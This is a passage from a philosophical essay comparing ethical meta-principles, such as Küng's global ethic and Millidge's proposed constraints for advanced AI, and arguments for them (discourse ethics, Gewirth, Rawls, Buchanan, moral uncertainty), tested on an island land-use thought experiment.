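The Parliament of the World's Religions' *Declaration Toward a Global Ethic* (1993), prepared by the theologian Hans Küng, proposes a "minimal fundamental consensus" among religions as the basis for a better global order. Its two general principles are to treat every human being humanely and to treat others as you wish them to treat you. Four "irrevocable directives" follow, each based on an old commandment.

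1. Commitment to a culture of non-violence and respect for life ("You shall not kill").
2. Commitment to a culture of solidarity and a just economic order ("You shall not steal").
3. Commitment to a culture of tolerance and a life of truthfulness ("You shall not lie").
4. Commitment to a culture of equal rights and partnership between men and women ("You shall not commit sexual immorality").

Küng called the directives irrevocable because they do not change, and unconditional because they apply to everyone, according to the Berkley Center's *The Global Ethic*. The Parliament of the World's Religions has since added a fifth. Most of the directives are not procedural norms in Herstein and Malcai's sense, since a ban on killing, for example, is not a norm about other norms. Some of the agreement depends on vague wording. Religions differ a great deal over what counts as sexual immorality, and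 universal consensus on sexual ethics will be difficult, according to the declaration itself.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a longer list in August 2026, as a target for advanced AI. Millidge rejects building AI simply to obey particular people, because this would concentrate power in their hands. Building it to pursue a final account of the good is also dangerous, because any error in that account could become permanent. The AI should instead maintain the conditions under which people can keep working out what is good. It would enforce six constraints against anyone who tried to break them, including itself:

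1. **Corrigibility, or non-irreversibility.** Keep options open wherever sensible, including the option of returning to an earlier state if a large majority chooses it. Humans keep some oversight of the moral system. Anyone who wants to close off valuable possibilities globally, or to remove governance mechanisms or independent evaluators, must clear "extremely high hurdles".
2. **Retrievability and update transparency.** Present and future moralities must remain intelligible to each other. Records must show how and why people made each major moral change, ideally so that they can reverse it.
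3. **Plurality, diversity and non-domination.** No single agent decides everything. Even an all-powerful AI may punish others only through recognised legal channels, in which it can lose.
4. **Slack for illegible exploration and local autonomy.** Some resources go to those whose values do not look good by current standards. The central authority leaves people's local affairs alone unless they threaten others or the stability of the whole system.
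5. **A rights floor for existing moral patients, and no shrinking of the moral circle.** Moral patients are beings whose interests matter morally. Their rights include at least not being killed, having enough resources to survive, freedom from torture and from suffering imposed without consent, freedom from local domination, and access to the governance system.
6. **Preservation of independent moral agency and of the process of moral discovery.** People must keep real influence over the future. AI systems may not absorb them into a single mind or stage-manage their moral debates.

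Millidge writes that the constraints "can, and probably should, encode substantive moral content", and the rights floor clearly does. Much of the rest reads like a detailed version of Deutsch's rule, because a society can notice and undo its mistakes only if it has records, rival judges and a way to reverse decisions. Millidge calls the list a first start that may have gaps and redundancies, and adds separate rules for updating moral views.

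### The lists compared

In the table, a welfare floor is a minimum standard of living that everyone must have, and exit is a person's freedom to leave a community or arrangement.

| | Principles | Who counts | Welfare floor | Exit protected | Forbidden outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch | 1 | Not specified | No | Only where leaving is a means of correcting mistakes | Destroying the means of correcting mistakes |
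| Hampshire | 1 | Every side in a conflict | Not in the principle itself | No | Deciding without hearing the other side |
| Engelhardt | 1 between moral strangers | Persons able to give or refuse permission | No, though communities may create one | Yes, unless the person agreed to stay | Acting on people without their permission |
| Nozick | 4 layers, 1 enforceable | Adults, in the enforceable layer | No | Yes, by implication | Murder, enslavement and other violations of negative rights |
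| Duettmann, Miller and Peterson | 1 | Anything that pursues goals and acts as if it chooses | No | Yes | Forcing others into an arrangement |
| Parliament of the World's Religions | 4 directives under 2 general principles | Every human being, with protection for animals and plants | Yes, but with no set amount | Not explicitly | Killing, torture, theft, lying and sexual immorality |
| Millidge | 6 | All existing moral patients | Yes, at least enough to survive | Not by name, but non-domination implies it | At least killing, torture and punishment outside legal channels |

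### A community that forbids its members to leave

Suppose the farming community rules that nobody born into it may move to the forest. Engelhardt, Nozick and *Gaming the Future* would all condemn this for much the same reason, which is that those born on the farms never agreed to stay. *Meet the Players* is the most direct, since it holds that the right not to cooperate makes the right to cooperate meaningful.

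The case is harder if every adult farmer has sworn a lifelong oath to stay. Engelhardt's principle requires people to do what they have contracted to do, so the oath could be a reason to hold them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick allowed people to sell themselves into slavery, although he imagined a utopia of communities that people could freely join and leave. Sanchez notes that Nozick later came to think some rights are inalienable. A principle of consent needs a further rule about whether people can consent to give up their power to withdraw it.

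Hampshire would judge the farmers by how they made and applied their rule. They act unjustly if they seize a runaway without a hearing. If an assembly hears her case and then rejects it, it has met both his conditions, though he might still object to the domination involved. This seems to be a gap in a list with one procedural principle, because a person could get a fair hearing every year and never be allowed to leave.

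Under Deutsch's rule, the ban is wrong to the extent that leaving is a way to correct mistakes. Departures show a community that it has a problem. But if the farmers kept a free press and regular elections, they could say they had removed only one means of correction. The ban looks worse if the rule protects individuals as well as communities, because someone who finds that she or her parents chose the wrong life for her can often correct the mistake only by leaving.

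The 1993 declaration has no explicit right to leave. Its closest provisions are a right to the "free development of personality" and a warning that religious leaders who stir up hatred deserve "the loss of their adherents", which assumes that adherents can leave. It also endorses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects leaving a country and changing one's religion. Under Millidge's constraints, an AI should leave unusual communities alone, but it may intervene when one threatens other agents or when somebody asks for help, as a farmer who wants to leave could. The longer list protects her only if whoever applies it ranks her freedom from domination above her community's autonomy.

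### A minority left hungry

Now suppose that blight destroys the nuts and mushrooms the foresters live on. The farmers are in the majority and have full barns. They hear the foresters' request for grain and vote it down, without threatening anyone or taking anything.

Engelhardt's principle of permission gives the foresters no claim. Weiner (1997), in *Beyond forbearance as the moral foundation for a health care system*, explains that in medicine the principle secures everyone's right to buy care privately, while basic care for those who cannot pay depends on beneficence and is "always optional". *Moral vulnerability among moral strangers* objects that where inequality is severe, an ethics of permission alone can expose people to exploitation and exclusion. The foresters, for example, might agree to almost anything for a sack of grain, and their agreement would count as permission.

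Saying that the farmers coerce no one also assumes that they own the grain. If a hungry forester walks into a barn and fills a bag, a farmer will have to use force to stop her. Under a principle of permission or respect, this force counts as protecting property, and the forester is the wrongdoer. So the lists that forbid coercion already contain a judgement about who may eat the grain, but readers may miss it because it is in the lists' account of ownership.

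Under Nozick's higher layers, the farmers would be urged to help, but nobody could make them. His wording of the basic principle is a little more generous. In the passage Sanchez quotes, a group "should extend social cooperation" to another if doing so benefits the other group and leaves its own members no worse off. If the farmers' surplus would otherwise rot, this seems to favour sharing it. Sanchez argues that the principle might even allow some compulsory aid, if the better-off gain more from the resulting cooperation than they lose by giving it. That would help foresters who could become useful trading partners, but not those too old or sick to offer anything in return.

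Under voluntary cooperation the farmers may also refuse, because players are free not to deal. Improvements are measured from the present state of the world, in which the foresters are hungry. A forced transfer of grain would leave the farmers worse off than they are now, so it fails the test even if it saves lives. The foresters can hardly hold out for a fairer offer, unlike the second player in the ten-token game.

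Hampshire reaches a different result from the others with a single principle, but only by going beyond his own, "hear the other side". The farmers gave the foresters a hearing, so the procedure was fair. But he also counted starvation among the evils that people should avert at "almost all costs", however much their ideas of the good differ, and he accepted that people may override procedural justice to prevent widespread misery. He presumably would have wanted the farmers to share.

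It is unclear what follows from Deutsch's rule. The farmers know how to feed people, so ignorance is not the problem. A commenter on *Book Review The Beginning of Infinity* insists that Deutsch rejects sacrificing some people even if others go on creating knowledge, and that his rule covers individuals as well as institutions and nations. On that reading, starvation destroys a person's ability to correct mistakes. But the farmers did not cause the blight, so someone would have to show that letting people starve counts as destroying that ability.

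The farmers directly violate the principles proposed by the Parliament of the World's Religions and by Millidge. The Parliament's declaration prohibits using possessions "without concern for the needs of society and Earth", and calls for the protection and support of minorities. Millidge's floor guarantees enough resources to survive. Neither list specifies how much grain each farmer must give. Millidge expects a civilisation with advanced AI to be rich enough to provide the floor easily, but an island with 100 plots and a bad harvest is not.

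### An irreversible choice that everyone accepts

Finally, suppose the foresters change their minds. Every islander now wants to clear all 100 plots, even though this will wipe out a tree species found nowhere else.

The three lists built on consent permit the change, because nobody has refused permission, it violates nobody's negative rights, and everyone prefers it, which makes it a Pareto improvement. The people who might have objected are not yet born, so they cannot refuse permission or reveal preferences. This result is awkward for Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, who open *Meet the Players* by telling readers that they are choosing which games to pass on to future generations.

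The principle "hear the other side" does slightly better. Nobody at the meeting takes the other side, but Hampshire thought that a rational person rehearses opposing arguments in her own mind, and the islanders could appoint someone to argue for the trees or for their grandchildren. The principle would still allow them to clear the land after hearing those arguments.

Whether Deutsch's rule forbids an irreversible choice depends on what the choice destroys. Losing the trees is permanent, but the islanders could still discover that it was a mistake and change how they treat other species. Suppose they instead voted unanimously to abolish elections and ban criticism forever. Deutsch's rule would forbid this, protecting them from their own unanimous error, while a theory that relies on consent has trouble explaining what is wrong with it.

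The declaration and Millidge's list also cover the trees. The Parliament of the World's Religions affirms a special responsibility to future generations and condemns "ruthless destruction of the biosphere", though the islanders could reply that clearing land to grow food is not ruthless. Millidge would require them to meet a very high standard before removing a possibility from the whole world, and unanimity among those now alive would not automatically meet it. This requirement takes away some of the islanders' control over their own land, and if clearing it would have been a good idea, their children go without the farms.

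### What a longer list costs

The more principles a list has, the more ways they can conflict. If the foresters were starving and the islanders could feed them only by ploughing the last ancient plots, the declaration's concern for the hungry would be a reason to plough and its concern for the natural world a reason not to. The islanders would have to rank the two, and so would be comparing people's food with forest again, the kind of argument they had adopted an upper tier to avoid. A list with a single principle, such as "hear the other side", has no such conflicts, although people can still disagree about how to apply it.

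Millidge argues that specific values are also harder to maintain and more fragile, and that a mistake in specifying them could be catastrophic. Errors in thin values do less harm, but people who hold only thin values could drift, one permissible step at a time, into a society that we would find terrible. Detail can also reduce agreement, since a religious community that accepts the 1993 declaration's ban on killing may reject its directive on men and women.

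Even so, a short list with a modest welfare floor seems better than one without. Hunger undermines what the shorter lists protect, because starving people cannot argue their case well or refuse a bad bargain. Hampshire was probably also right that people with very different ideals agree that starvation is an evil. They agree much less about who should pay to prevent it, so anyone who adds a floor has to take a side on at least one question about how goods are distributed.

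## What could justify the rules to people who disagree about the good

Suppose the farmers are the larger community and would win any vote on the land. They may well ask why they should accept meta-principles that can only slow them down. Telling a farmer that the rules protect the forest won't persuade her, because she doesn't think the forest needs protecting. A justification has to start from something she and the foresters both accept. Philosophers and economists have tried starting from the fact that people argue, from the fact that people act, from what people would agree to in suitable circumstances, and from the possibility that people are wrong about what is good.

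### Discourse ethics

Discourse ethics is the main form of procedural ethics. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed it from the 1970s onwards. Its central idea is that people test a moral norm by arguing about it with everyone it affects. Habermas reworded his two principles several times, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* recounts, but in substance they are these:

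- **(D), the discourse principle.** A norm can claim to be valid only if everyone it affects approves of it, or could approve of it, as a participant in a practical discourse.
- **(U), the principle of universalization.** A norm is valid only if everyone concerned could freely accept the consequences and side effects that general compliance would foreseeably have for each person's interests and values.

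(D) connects validity with possible agreement, and (U) specifies what people would have to agree to. On the island, "the larger community decides the use of all 100 plots" would probably fail (U), since the foresters can foresee losing every tree. "Take turns picking plots" is more likely to pass. The agreement must also rest on reasons everyone finds convincing. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) distinguishes this kind of agreement from a contract that each party signs for its own benefit.

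Habermas borrowed a sample of rules for such a discussion from Robert Alexy:

1. Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may (a) question any assertion, (b) introduce any assertion, and (c) express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion, inside or outside the discussion, to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

Alexy's full system is longer. As Alexy's *Problems of Discourse Theory* (1988) explains, it also requires consistency, clear language, sincerity and attention to consequences.

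Apel and Habermas thought that people who argue cannot coherently reject such rules, and their test for this is whether rejecting them involves a performative contradiction. As Kettner explains in *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch*, a performative contradiction holds between what a speaker claims and something she must presuppose to make a claim at all. A standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." The two halves don't contradict each other in the ordinary sense, since both could be true, but a person who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it.

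Habermas gave an example closer to the island's problem in a 1983 essay. People cannot sensibly say that they kept some of those affected by a norm out of the discussion and thereby convinced themselves that the norm was justified. They can say they made a decision that way, but "convinced" implies that they heard the objections.

Apel built an ultimate justification on this test. According to Kettner, Apel considers a claim ultimately justified only if anyone who argues against it commits a performative contradiction and anyone who tries to deduce it from premises begs the question by already relying on it. Habermas was more cautious, using the test to identify the rules of discourse but not thinking it proved them.

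The argument from discourse to morality then runs roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who seriously argues about whether a norm is right must accept the rules of discourse, on pain of performative contradiction.
2. To justify a norm is to give the people it affects reasons to accept it.
3. People who argue under the rules of discourse can all accept a norm only if each of them can accept what it would do to everyone's interests.
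4. Therefore a norm is valid only if it satisfies (U).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all of Habermas's critics and nearly all his followers reject the derivation of (U), and he came to present (U) as a hypothesis that best explains our moral practice. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib proposed dropping (U) and supporting (D) with two further premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. These are moral premises, however, and a farmer can reject them without contradicting herself.

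A two-tier theory may not need (U). "Hear the other side" is already close to one of Alexy's rules, so premise 1 would provide most of the justification for it if the premise were broad enough in scope.

### Rules for arguing and rules for acting

Three farmers can show what premise 1 covers. Ruth goes to the island meeting, lets everyone speak and answers every question sincerely. That night, with the discussion unfinished, she starts ploughing. Tom holds a meeting for farmers only, where they conclude that ploughing is fair to the foresters. Ines ploughs without going to any meetings or making any claims about fairness.

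Tom commits a performative contradiction because he claims to have justified the ploughing to people whose objections he refused to hear. Ruth doesn't, at least if she never implied that she would wait, since nothing she asserted conflicts with what she presupposed in asserting it. Ines doesn't either, because she asserts nothing.

Habermas admitted much of this in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He wrote that people who communicate are subject to a "must" of "weak transcendental necessity", because they cannot communicate without certain presuppositions, but that this is not yet the "must" of a rule of action. Velasco (2020), in *O debate Habermas versus Apel sobre a ética do discurso*, likewise separates what arguers presuppose from what they are morally obliged to do, and thinks that Habermas and Apel mixed up the two questions in their dispute. Schelkshorn makes the point more harshly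 in *Dialogical reason and the foundations of intercultural ethics*, accusing discourse ethics of an "intellectualistic fallacy" because it reduces morality to the norms of discourse.

One reply, Habermas's own, is that nobody can really opt out, because people in modern societies coordinate their lives by talking, and to talk is to make claims that others may challenge. That seems true of language in general, but Ines only has to refuse one argument with one group of people. She can still chat with her family, haggle over seed and argue about the weather.

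Alexy offered a more pragmatic reply, suggesting that even a ruler with no interest in being right will usually last longer by giving people reasons than by relying on force alone. This may well be true, but it only shows that the ruler should appear to justify himself. If propaganda works just as well, Alexy's point gives the ruler no reason to prefer a fair hearing.

Apel tried to extend the rules beyond discussion. He held that everyone who argues shares responsibility with all actual and possible participants for treating one another as free and equal. He also conceded, in Kettner's summary, that (U) would be unobjectionable only in a world where people normally settled moral disputes by discourse. In any other world, discourse ethics needs supplementary principles for dealing with people who won't talk. But Ines, if she argued at all, would dispute that she owes the foresters anything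 as *possible* participants.

The gap between arguing and acting also lets people draw different conclusions from the same starting point. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a student of Habermas, argued that nobody can argue without exclusive control of their own body and of the resources that keep them alive. He concluded that anyone who argues has already accepted private property, and he used this to reject most of what governments do. The same objection applies to him, because a person's need to control her body and some food while she argues doesn't show that she owns land.

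In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas describes people who have lost their shared beliefs about the good but stay resolved to deliberate, rather than settle their conflicts by violence or even by compromise. He adds that even for them there is "no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action", because they may know what is right and still do something else. So the argument is addressed to people who already want to justify themselves to each other. This limits its reach, though perhaps less than it seems to, because people who take land from their neighbours very often claim to be in the right. The argument gives Tom good reason to open his meeting, but it gives Ines no reason to come.

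### Gewirth's argument from agency

Ines can refuse to argue, but she can hardly refuse to act. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive rights from action alone. He called his method dialectical, meaning that each step is something an agent must accept from her own point of view. Any agent, including Ines, could put the steps to herself like this:

1. I act for purposes.
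2. I regard my purposes as good, at least good enough to act for.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purposes at all, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore hold that other people ought not to take them from me. In other words, I must claim a right to freedom and well-being.
5. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that every agent has the same right.

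Gewirth defined freedom as control over one's own behaviour by unforced choice. Well-being starts with life, health and food, and extends to the abilities people need to improve their situation. The resulting rule, which he called the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of those they affect as well as their own.

The argument suits a two-tier theory because none of its premises concerns anyone's particular purposes. A forester needs freedom and food to look after trees, just as a farmer needs them to grow wheat. Step 5 also has a good defence. If Ines based her right on being a farmer, she would have to agree that she would lose it when she stopped farming, although she would still need her freedom and well-being just as much.

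Most critics attack step 4, which infers your duty from my need. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something is different from having a right to it, and that claims of right make sense only where people already have social rules of a certain kind. A chess player needs to keep her king safe to win, but she thinks that she ought to defend it, not that her opponent ought to leave it alone.

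Gewirth's supporters, chiefly Deryck Beyleveld in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), reply that a chess player who loses her king can go on to other purposes, whereas an agent who loses all her freedom and well-being cannot pursue anything. If she denied that others ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone, she would accept that they may destroy her ability to act, which conflicts with regarding that ability as necessary.

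That reply does not seem to close the gap. Ines can consistently think that the foresters have no duty to spare her and that she had therefore better lock her door. She still values her freedom but expects to protect it herself. There is also a problem with either reading of the "ought" in step 4. If it expresses only what Ines needs others to do, then step 6 shows that every agent will need something similar, which gives Ines no reason to provide it. If it expresses a reason for other people, Gewirth has assumed what he set out to prove, that one person's needs give reasons to another.

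David Enoch raised a related worry in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose that acting does commit people to certain standards. Someone could still ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does much the same things without the commitment. Defenders answer that nobody can step outside agency to ask this. This answer helps Gewirth more than Apel, since Ines has already left the argument about the land.

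Steps 5 and 6 are still useful against a common opponent. Few people treat being robbed as merely a failure of their own defences. If someone steals Ines's seed and she complains that she has been *wronged*, she has granted that her needs give other people reasons. She will then find it hard to explain why the foresters' needs do not.

### Agreement behind a veil

Another approach is to ask which rules people would choose if they could not tailor them to their own advantage.

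1. Rules are fair to people with different ideas of the good if all of them would choose those rules when nobody could rig the choice.
2. People who do not know how a rule will affect them cannot rig the choice of it.
3. Behind such a veil, people would choose certain meta-principles.
4. Therefore those meta-principles are fair, and people have reason to keep to them even when they lose by doing so.

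The two best-known veils differ in what they hide. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, in *A Theory of Justice*, the parties know general facts about societies but nothing particular about themselves. They do not know their class, talents, sex, religion or generation, or even what they think makes a life good. An islander behind it does not know whether she is a farmer or a forester.

Rawls argued that parties in this position would insist on equal liberty of conscience. Each may hold religious or moral convictions that she could not bear to give up, and she does not know whether most people share them. If she let the majority suppress other views, she would risk having her own suppressed. The parties would also choose fair opportunities and allow only those economic inequalities that help the worst off.

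The economist John Harsanyi, who had used a similar device in the 1950s, argued instead that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose whatever gives the highest average welfare. That could mean giving all the land to the farmers if there were enough of them. Rawls replied that the parties have no basis for assigning such chances and should guard against the worst outcome. Experimenters have since tested what people choose behind artificial veils of ignorance, but the philosophical dispute is about what they should choose.

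Alexy objects instead that Rawls's parties have no differences left, so anyone picked at random can choose for all of them. The choice is therefore one person's decision, whereas participants in a discourse start with their actual convictions and may change them when they hear one another.

James Buchanan wanted a veil that could apply to real people. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), he and Gordon Tullock imagined people who know who they are and what they want, but must choose a rule that will apply to many decisions over many years. They cannot easily predict whether they will be in the majority on each occasion. Brennan and Buchanan later called this the veil of uncertainty. The uncertainty grows as a rule becomes more general and lasts longer.

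A small calculation shows how uncertain the communities must be about winning a vote before they will agree to take turns. Suppose the islanders must choose between a single vote, whose winner gets all 100 plots, and taking turns, which gives each community 50. Suppose also that each additional plot matters less to a community than the one before, so that *n* plots are worth √*n* to it. A community whose chance of winning the vote is *p* can expect 10*p* from voting, because 100 plots are worth 10 and none are worth nothing. Taking turns is worth √50, or about 7.1. If each community thinks its chance is one half, both expect 5 from voting and choose turns. But if the farmers put their chance above about 71 per cent, they prefer the vote and no longer agree to take turns.

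The two veils therefore have opposite weaknesses. A farmer who knows that her community will be in the majority for decades is not behind Buchanan's veil, so his argument does not apply to her. Rawls's veil applies to everyone by stipulation, but she can ask why she should care what she would have chosen if she had not known who she was. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin shared Brennan and Buchanan's doubt about hypothetical agreements.

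Rawls answered that the veil is a way to work out what follows from something we already believe, which is that nobody should get to shape basic rules around the accident of being rich, or Protestant, or one of the majority. It is not meant to create an obligation out of an imaginary promise. That seems the right way to understand the argument, and it means that the argument depends heavily on premise 1. People who share this idea of fairness may find the veil very helpful, but it gives people who don't share it no independent reason to accept the rules.

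### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

By the time he published *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls had come to doubt that citizens of a free society would ever share one moral philosophy, including the one behind his own theory. He asked instead whether they could support the same political principles for different reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. For example, a devout farmer might accept freedom of conscience because she thinks God wants only willing worship, and a forester might accept it because she prizes independence.

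Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, which he compared to a treaty between two states that would each pursue their aims at the other's expense if they could. His example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so each side tolerated the other only while too weak to defeat it. The difference appears when the balance of power shifts, for example if the farmers' numbers double over twenty years. Farmers who accepted turn-taking as part of an overlapping consensus will keep taking turns, while farmers who accepted it as a truce will call for a vote on all 100 plots.

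Apel had given further reasons to think that a bargain is not a moral agreement. His chapter in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990) answers Hermann Lübbe, who had pointed to treaties such as those on whale quotas as a model of how people justify norms. Apel replied that mafia families can also agree, for instance, not to disturb one another's drug trade. Someone who signs purely out of self-interest privately reserves the option to cheat when nobody can punish her. Threats also help to set the terms. And the parties may find it convenient to agree at a third party's expense, as the farmers and foresters would if they settled their quarrel by dumping their waste on the next island.

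John Gray defends modus vivendi in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). Like Hampshire, Gray thinks people's different ideas of the good lead them to different views of justice, and he concludes that no principle of justice can settle every conflict between them. He would rather people look for terms on which they can live together in peace. Such a peace is more than Rawls's treaty between enemies, since Gray thinks nearly every way of life gives its members some interest in peaceful coexistence. Modus vivendi also has the advantage of applying to people who fail the test of fairness, since even farmers who think foresters are damned may want to avoid a war with them.

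Gray does not leave everything to bargaining, however. He holds that a legitimate modern government must, among other things, maintain the rule of law, meet everyone's basic needs and protect minorities. These requirements seem sound, but it is unclear how they follow from a search for peace. If the foresters are too few to cause trouble, the farmers can have peace without protecting them. Gray seems to rely on the belief that certain evils are bad for anyone, as Hampshire said of starvation.

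Rawls thought a truce could turn into something better. People who first accept toleration because they are tired of fighting may come to value it as they see it work, and their children may grow up taking it for granted. So a modus vivendi could be a good place for the islanders to start. Until attitudes change, though, the foresters have only as much protection as their own power gives them.

### The argument from moral uncertainty

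The remaining argument depends on the farmer admitting that she could be wrong about the value of forests, rather than on her being fair.

1. We do not know for certain which account of the good is right.
2. Evidence, argument or experience may show us that our present account is mistaken.
3. We can learn this, and act on it, only if certain conditions survive, including people who disagree with us, records of what we did and why, and choices that we can still reverse.
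4. Therefore, whatever we now value, we have reason to protect those conditions.

Deutsch's rule about the means of correcting mistakes rests on a similar thought. Millidge makes that thought more exact by treating uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. On Millidge's account, people should spread their credence (degree of belief) over many moral theories and adjust it as "moral data" come in. The term is deliberately broad and covers people's preferences, expressions of suffering, philosophical thought experiments and past changes in morality.

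The rule for shifting credence comes from statistics, where it is called maximum entropy. To avoid becoming more certain than the data require, people should choose the distribution of credence that fits the new data and is closest to their present one. If *q*(*T*) is the present credence in theory *T*, the new credences *p*(*T*) should minimize the sum of *p*(*T*) log [*p*(*T*)/*q*(*T*)] over all theories, subject to fitting the data.

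Suppose an islander gives 60 per cent credence to the view that grain matters more than forest and 40 per cent to the opposite view. Several farmers then spend a year in the forest and come back wanting to save it. If this result is three times as likely if forest matters more than if grain does, her credence in the grain view should fall to 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.4), which is one third. She now favours the forest view, but she could not have acted on it if she had already cleared the forest.

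Uncertainty can therefore make it worth waiting. Suppose the right choice about the land is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, and ploughing is irreversible. If the islanders waited a year, they would learn which view is right but would lose a harvest worth *c*. Someone whose credence in the grain view is *q*, where *q* is at least one half, expects 100*q* from ploughing now and 100 − *c* from waiting, so waiting is better if *c* is less than 100(1 − *q*). She should give up at most 40 to wait if her credence is 60 per cent, at most 1 if it is 99 per cent, and nothing if it is 100 per cent.

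So the argument does not work for someone who is certain about the good. No evidence can change a credence of 1, since every rival theory starts at zero and stays there. Millidge thinks such certainty is a mistake because nobody knows enough about the good to justify it. This is a plausible criticism of most people who say they are certain, but a farmer who believes that God told her to plough will answer that her evidence is better than Millidge supposes.

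John Stuart Mill had a reply for some of these people in *On Liberty* (1859). He distinguished between presuming an opinion is true because nobody has refuted it despite every opportunity, and assuming it is true to prevent anyone from refuting it. If a farmer is confident in her view because it has withstood criticism, she undermines that confidence by silencing her critics. This reply works well, but only against someone whose confidence depends on arguments.

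People who do have doubts face a further difficulty because some theories claim much higher stakes than others. Suppose a sect on the island holds that an hour of open debate condemns every listener to eternal torment. If the islanders multiply each theory's stakes by their credence in it, even a tiny credence in the sect's theory will outweigh everything else, and they should ban debate. Millidge recognises this problem of "fanatical" theories and proposes putting all theories on a common scale and giving less credence to arbitrary or complicated ones. These adjustments seem sensible, but they do not follow from uncertainty alone, and the sect would reject them.

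Uncertainty about the good doesn't justify all of Millidge's constraints. Millidge compares adopting a constraint to giving some moral possibilities a probability of zero. The ban on torture, for example, belongs on the list because almost every moral view we know of condemns torture, and it would belong there even if torture taught us something about the good. The argument from uncertainty best supports the constraints on records, rival judges and irreversible choices, but the floor of rights needs other support.

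### The principles that each argument supports

The four arguments lead to different upper tiers, and the argument from agreement leads to several, depending on the kind of agreement.

| Argument | Principles it supports best | People it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse ethics | Hear everyone a norm affects; do not silence or deceive them | Those who do not claim to be justified |
| Gewirth on agency | Do not take away anyone's freedom or basic well-being; help those in desperate need if the cost is small | Those who deny that one person's needs give reasons to another |
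| Rawls's veil of ignorance | Equal liberties; fair opportunities; an economy that favours the worst off | Those who see nothing unfair in rules shaped by the strong |
| Buchanan's veil of uncertainty | General, lasting rules that limit what any majority can take | Those who can predict that they will win |
| Modus vivendi | Keep the peace and honour the truce | Those strong enough to do without it |
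| Moral uncertainty | Protect critics, records and the option of turning back | Those who are certain |

"Hear the other side" has the broadest support. It follows almost directly from discourse ethics, the free speech that Rawls's parties would choose includes much of it, and people who doubt their own views need critics. Gewirth's argument supports it less directly, through the freedom of the people who want to speak. But these arguments support different versions of the principle. Someone who listens to learn whether she is wrong can stop once the foresters repeat themselves, and can ignore anyone who has nothing new to teach her, whereas under (D) she must hear everyone the norm affects, even if they have nothing new to say.

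The right to leave a community rests mainly on Gewirth's freedom and Rawls's liberties. Discourse ethics, like Hampshire's principle, offers less support, because the farmers could hear a woman who wants to leave and still keep her. She might reply that she could never freely accept a ban on leaving, but this appeals to (U), the part of discourse ethics with the weakest proof. Alexy did try to get from discourse to human rights in *Теорія дискурсу та права людини* ("Discourse Theory and Human Rights"). He first justifies the rules of discourse and then adds separate arguments from autonomy, consensus and democracy, so he evidently thought the rules were not enough by themselves.

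Gewirth and Rawls also give the best support for feeding the hungry foresters. Gewirth's right to well-being includes a right to help when others can give it without a comparable loss to themselves, as the farmers can because their barns are full. A person behind Rawls's veil would want a guaranteed minimum in case she turned out to be a forester. Buchanan's argument could support a kind of insurance against bad harvests, provided the islanders agree on it before anyone knows where the blight will strike, since farmers who already know they are safe would have little reason to agree.

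Moral uncertainty gives the clearest reason not to wipe out the last trees of a species when everyone alive wants to. Discourse ethics can partly address this case, because Habermas allowed participants to argue on behalf of people who cannot attend, including the unborn. But the participants then have to guess what the unborn would accept, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, leaves little difference between a real discussion and one that a single person conducts in her head. Alexy's theory has the further problem that even an ideal discourse of unlimited length might end with some people for a norm and others against it. He was prepared to call both positions correct, but the islanders could not both clear the trees and keep them.

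A defender of the upper tier could combine the arguments, much as Rawls combined people's reasons in an overlapping consensus. One islander would accept a hearing for the foresters because she wants to justify herself to them, another because she isn't sure she is right, and a third because her community might be outvoted next time. This seems more promising than repairing any single argument, and it favours a short list of principles, since fewer principles are supported by several arguments. The combined case still leaves out a farmer who is certain that ploughing is right, knows her side will stay in the majority, and does not care what the foresters think of her reasons. Only Gewirth's argument is addressed to her, and she can reject its fourth step without contradicting herself. The other islanders may have good reasons to hold her to the rules, but they will probably have to enforce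 them.

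## Comparison with political constitutions

To hold that farmer to the rules, the other islanders would need a way to decide whether she has broken one and what to do if she has. States have courts and police for this, under a constitution. A constitution looks much like an upper tier, since citizens pursue very different aims under a few rules that are usually harder to change than other laws. But much of what makes constitutions work comes from institutions that a moral theory doesn't have.

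### Hart's primary and secondary rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a classic account of how rules about rules can turn a set of customs into a legal system. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a society with no legislature, courts or officials. Its members live by primary rules, which require some actions, such as keeping promises, and forbid others, such as violence. Hart thought that only a small, close-knit community in stable surroundings could live this way. Any other would face three problems, and he described how each could be remedied by secondary rules, which are rules about the primary rules.

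1. People may be unsure what the rules are. A *rule of recognition* identifies them by some mark, such as their appearance on a public monument or their passage through a parliament.
2. The rules change only slowly, as habits harden into duties and old duties lapse. *Rules of change* empower someone to introduce and repeal rules. Similar rules let private people alter their own duties through contracts and wills.
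3. Disputes about whether someone has broken a rule may never end. *Rules of adjudication* empower someone to settle them.

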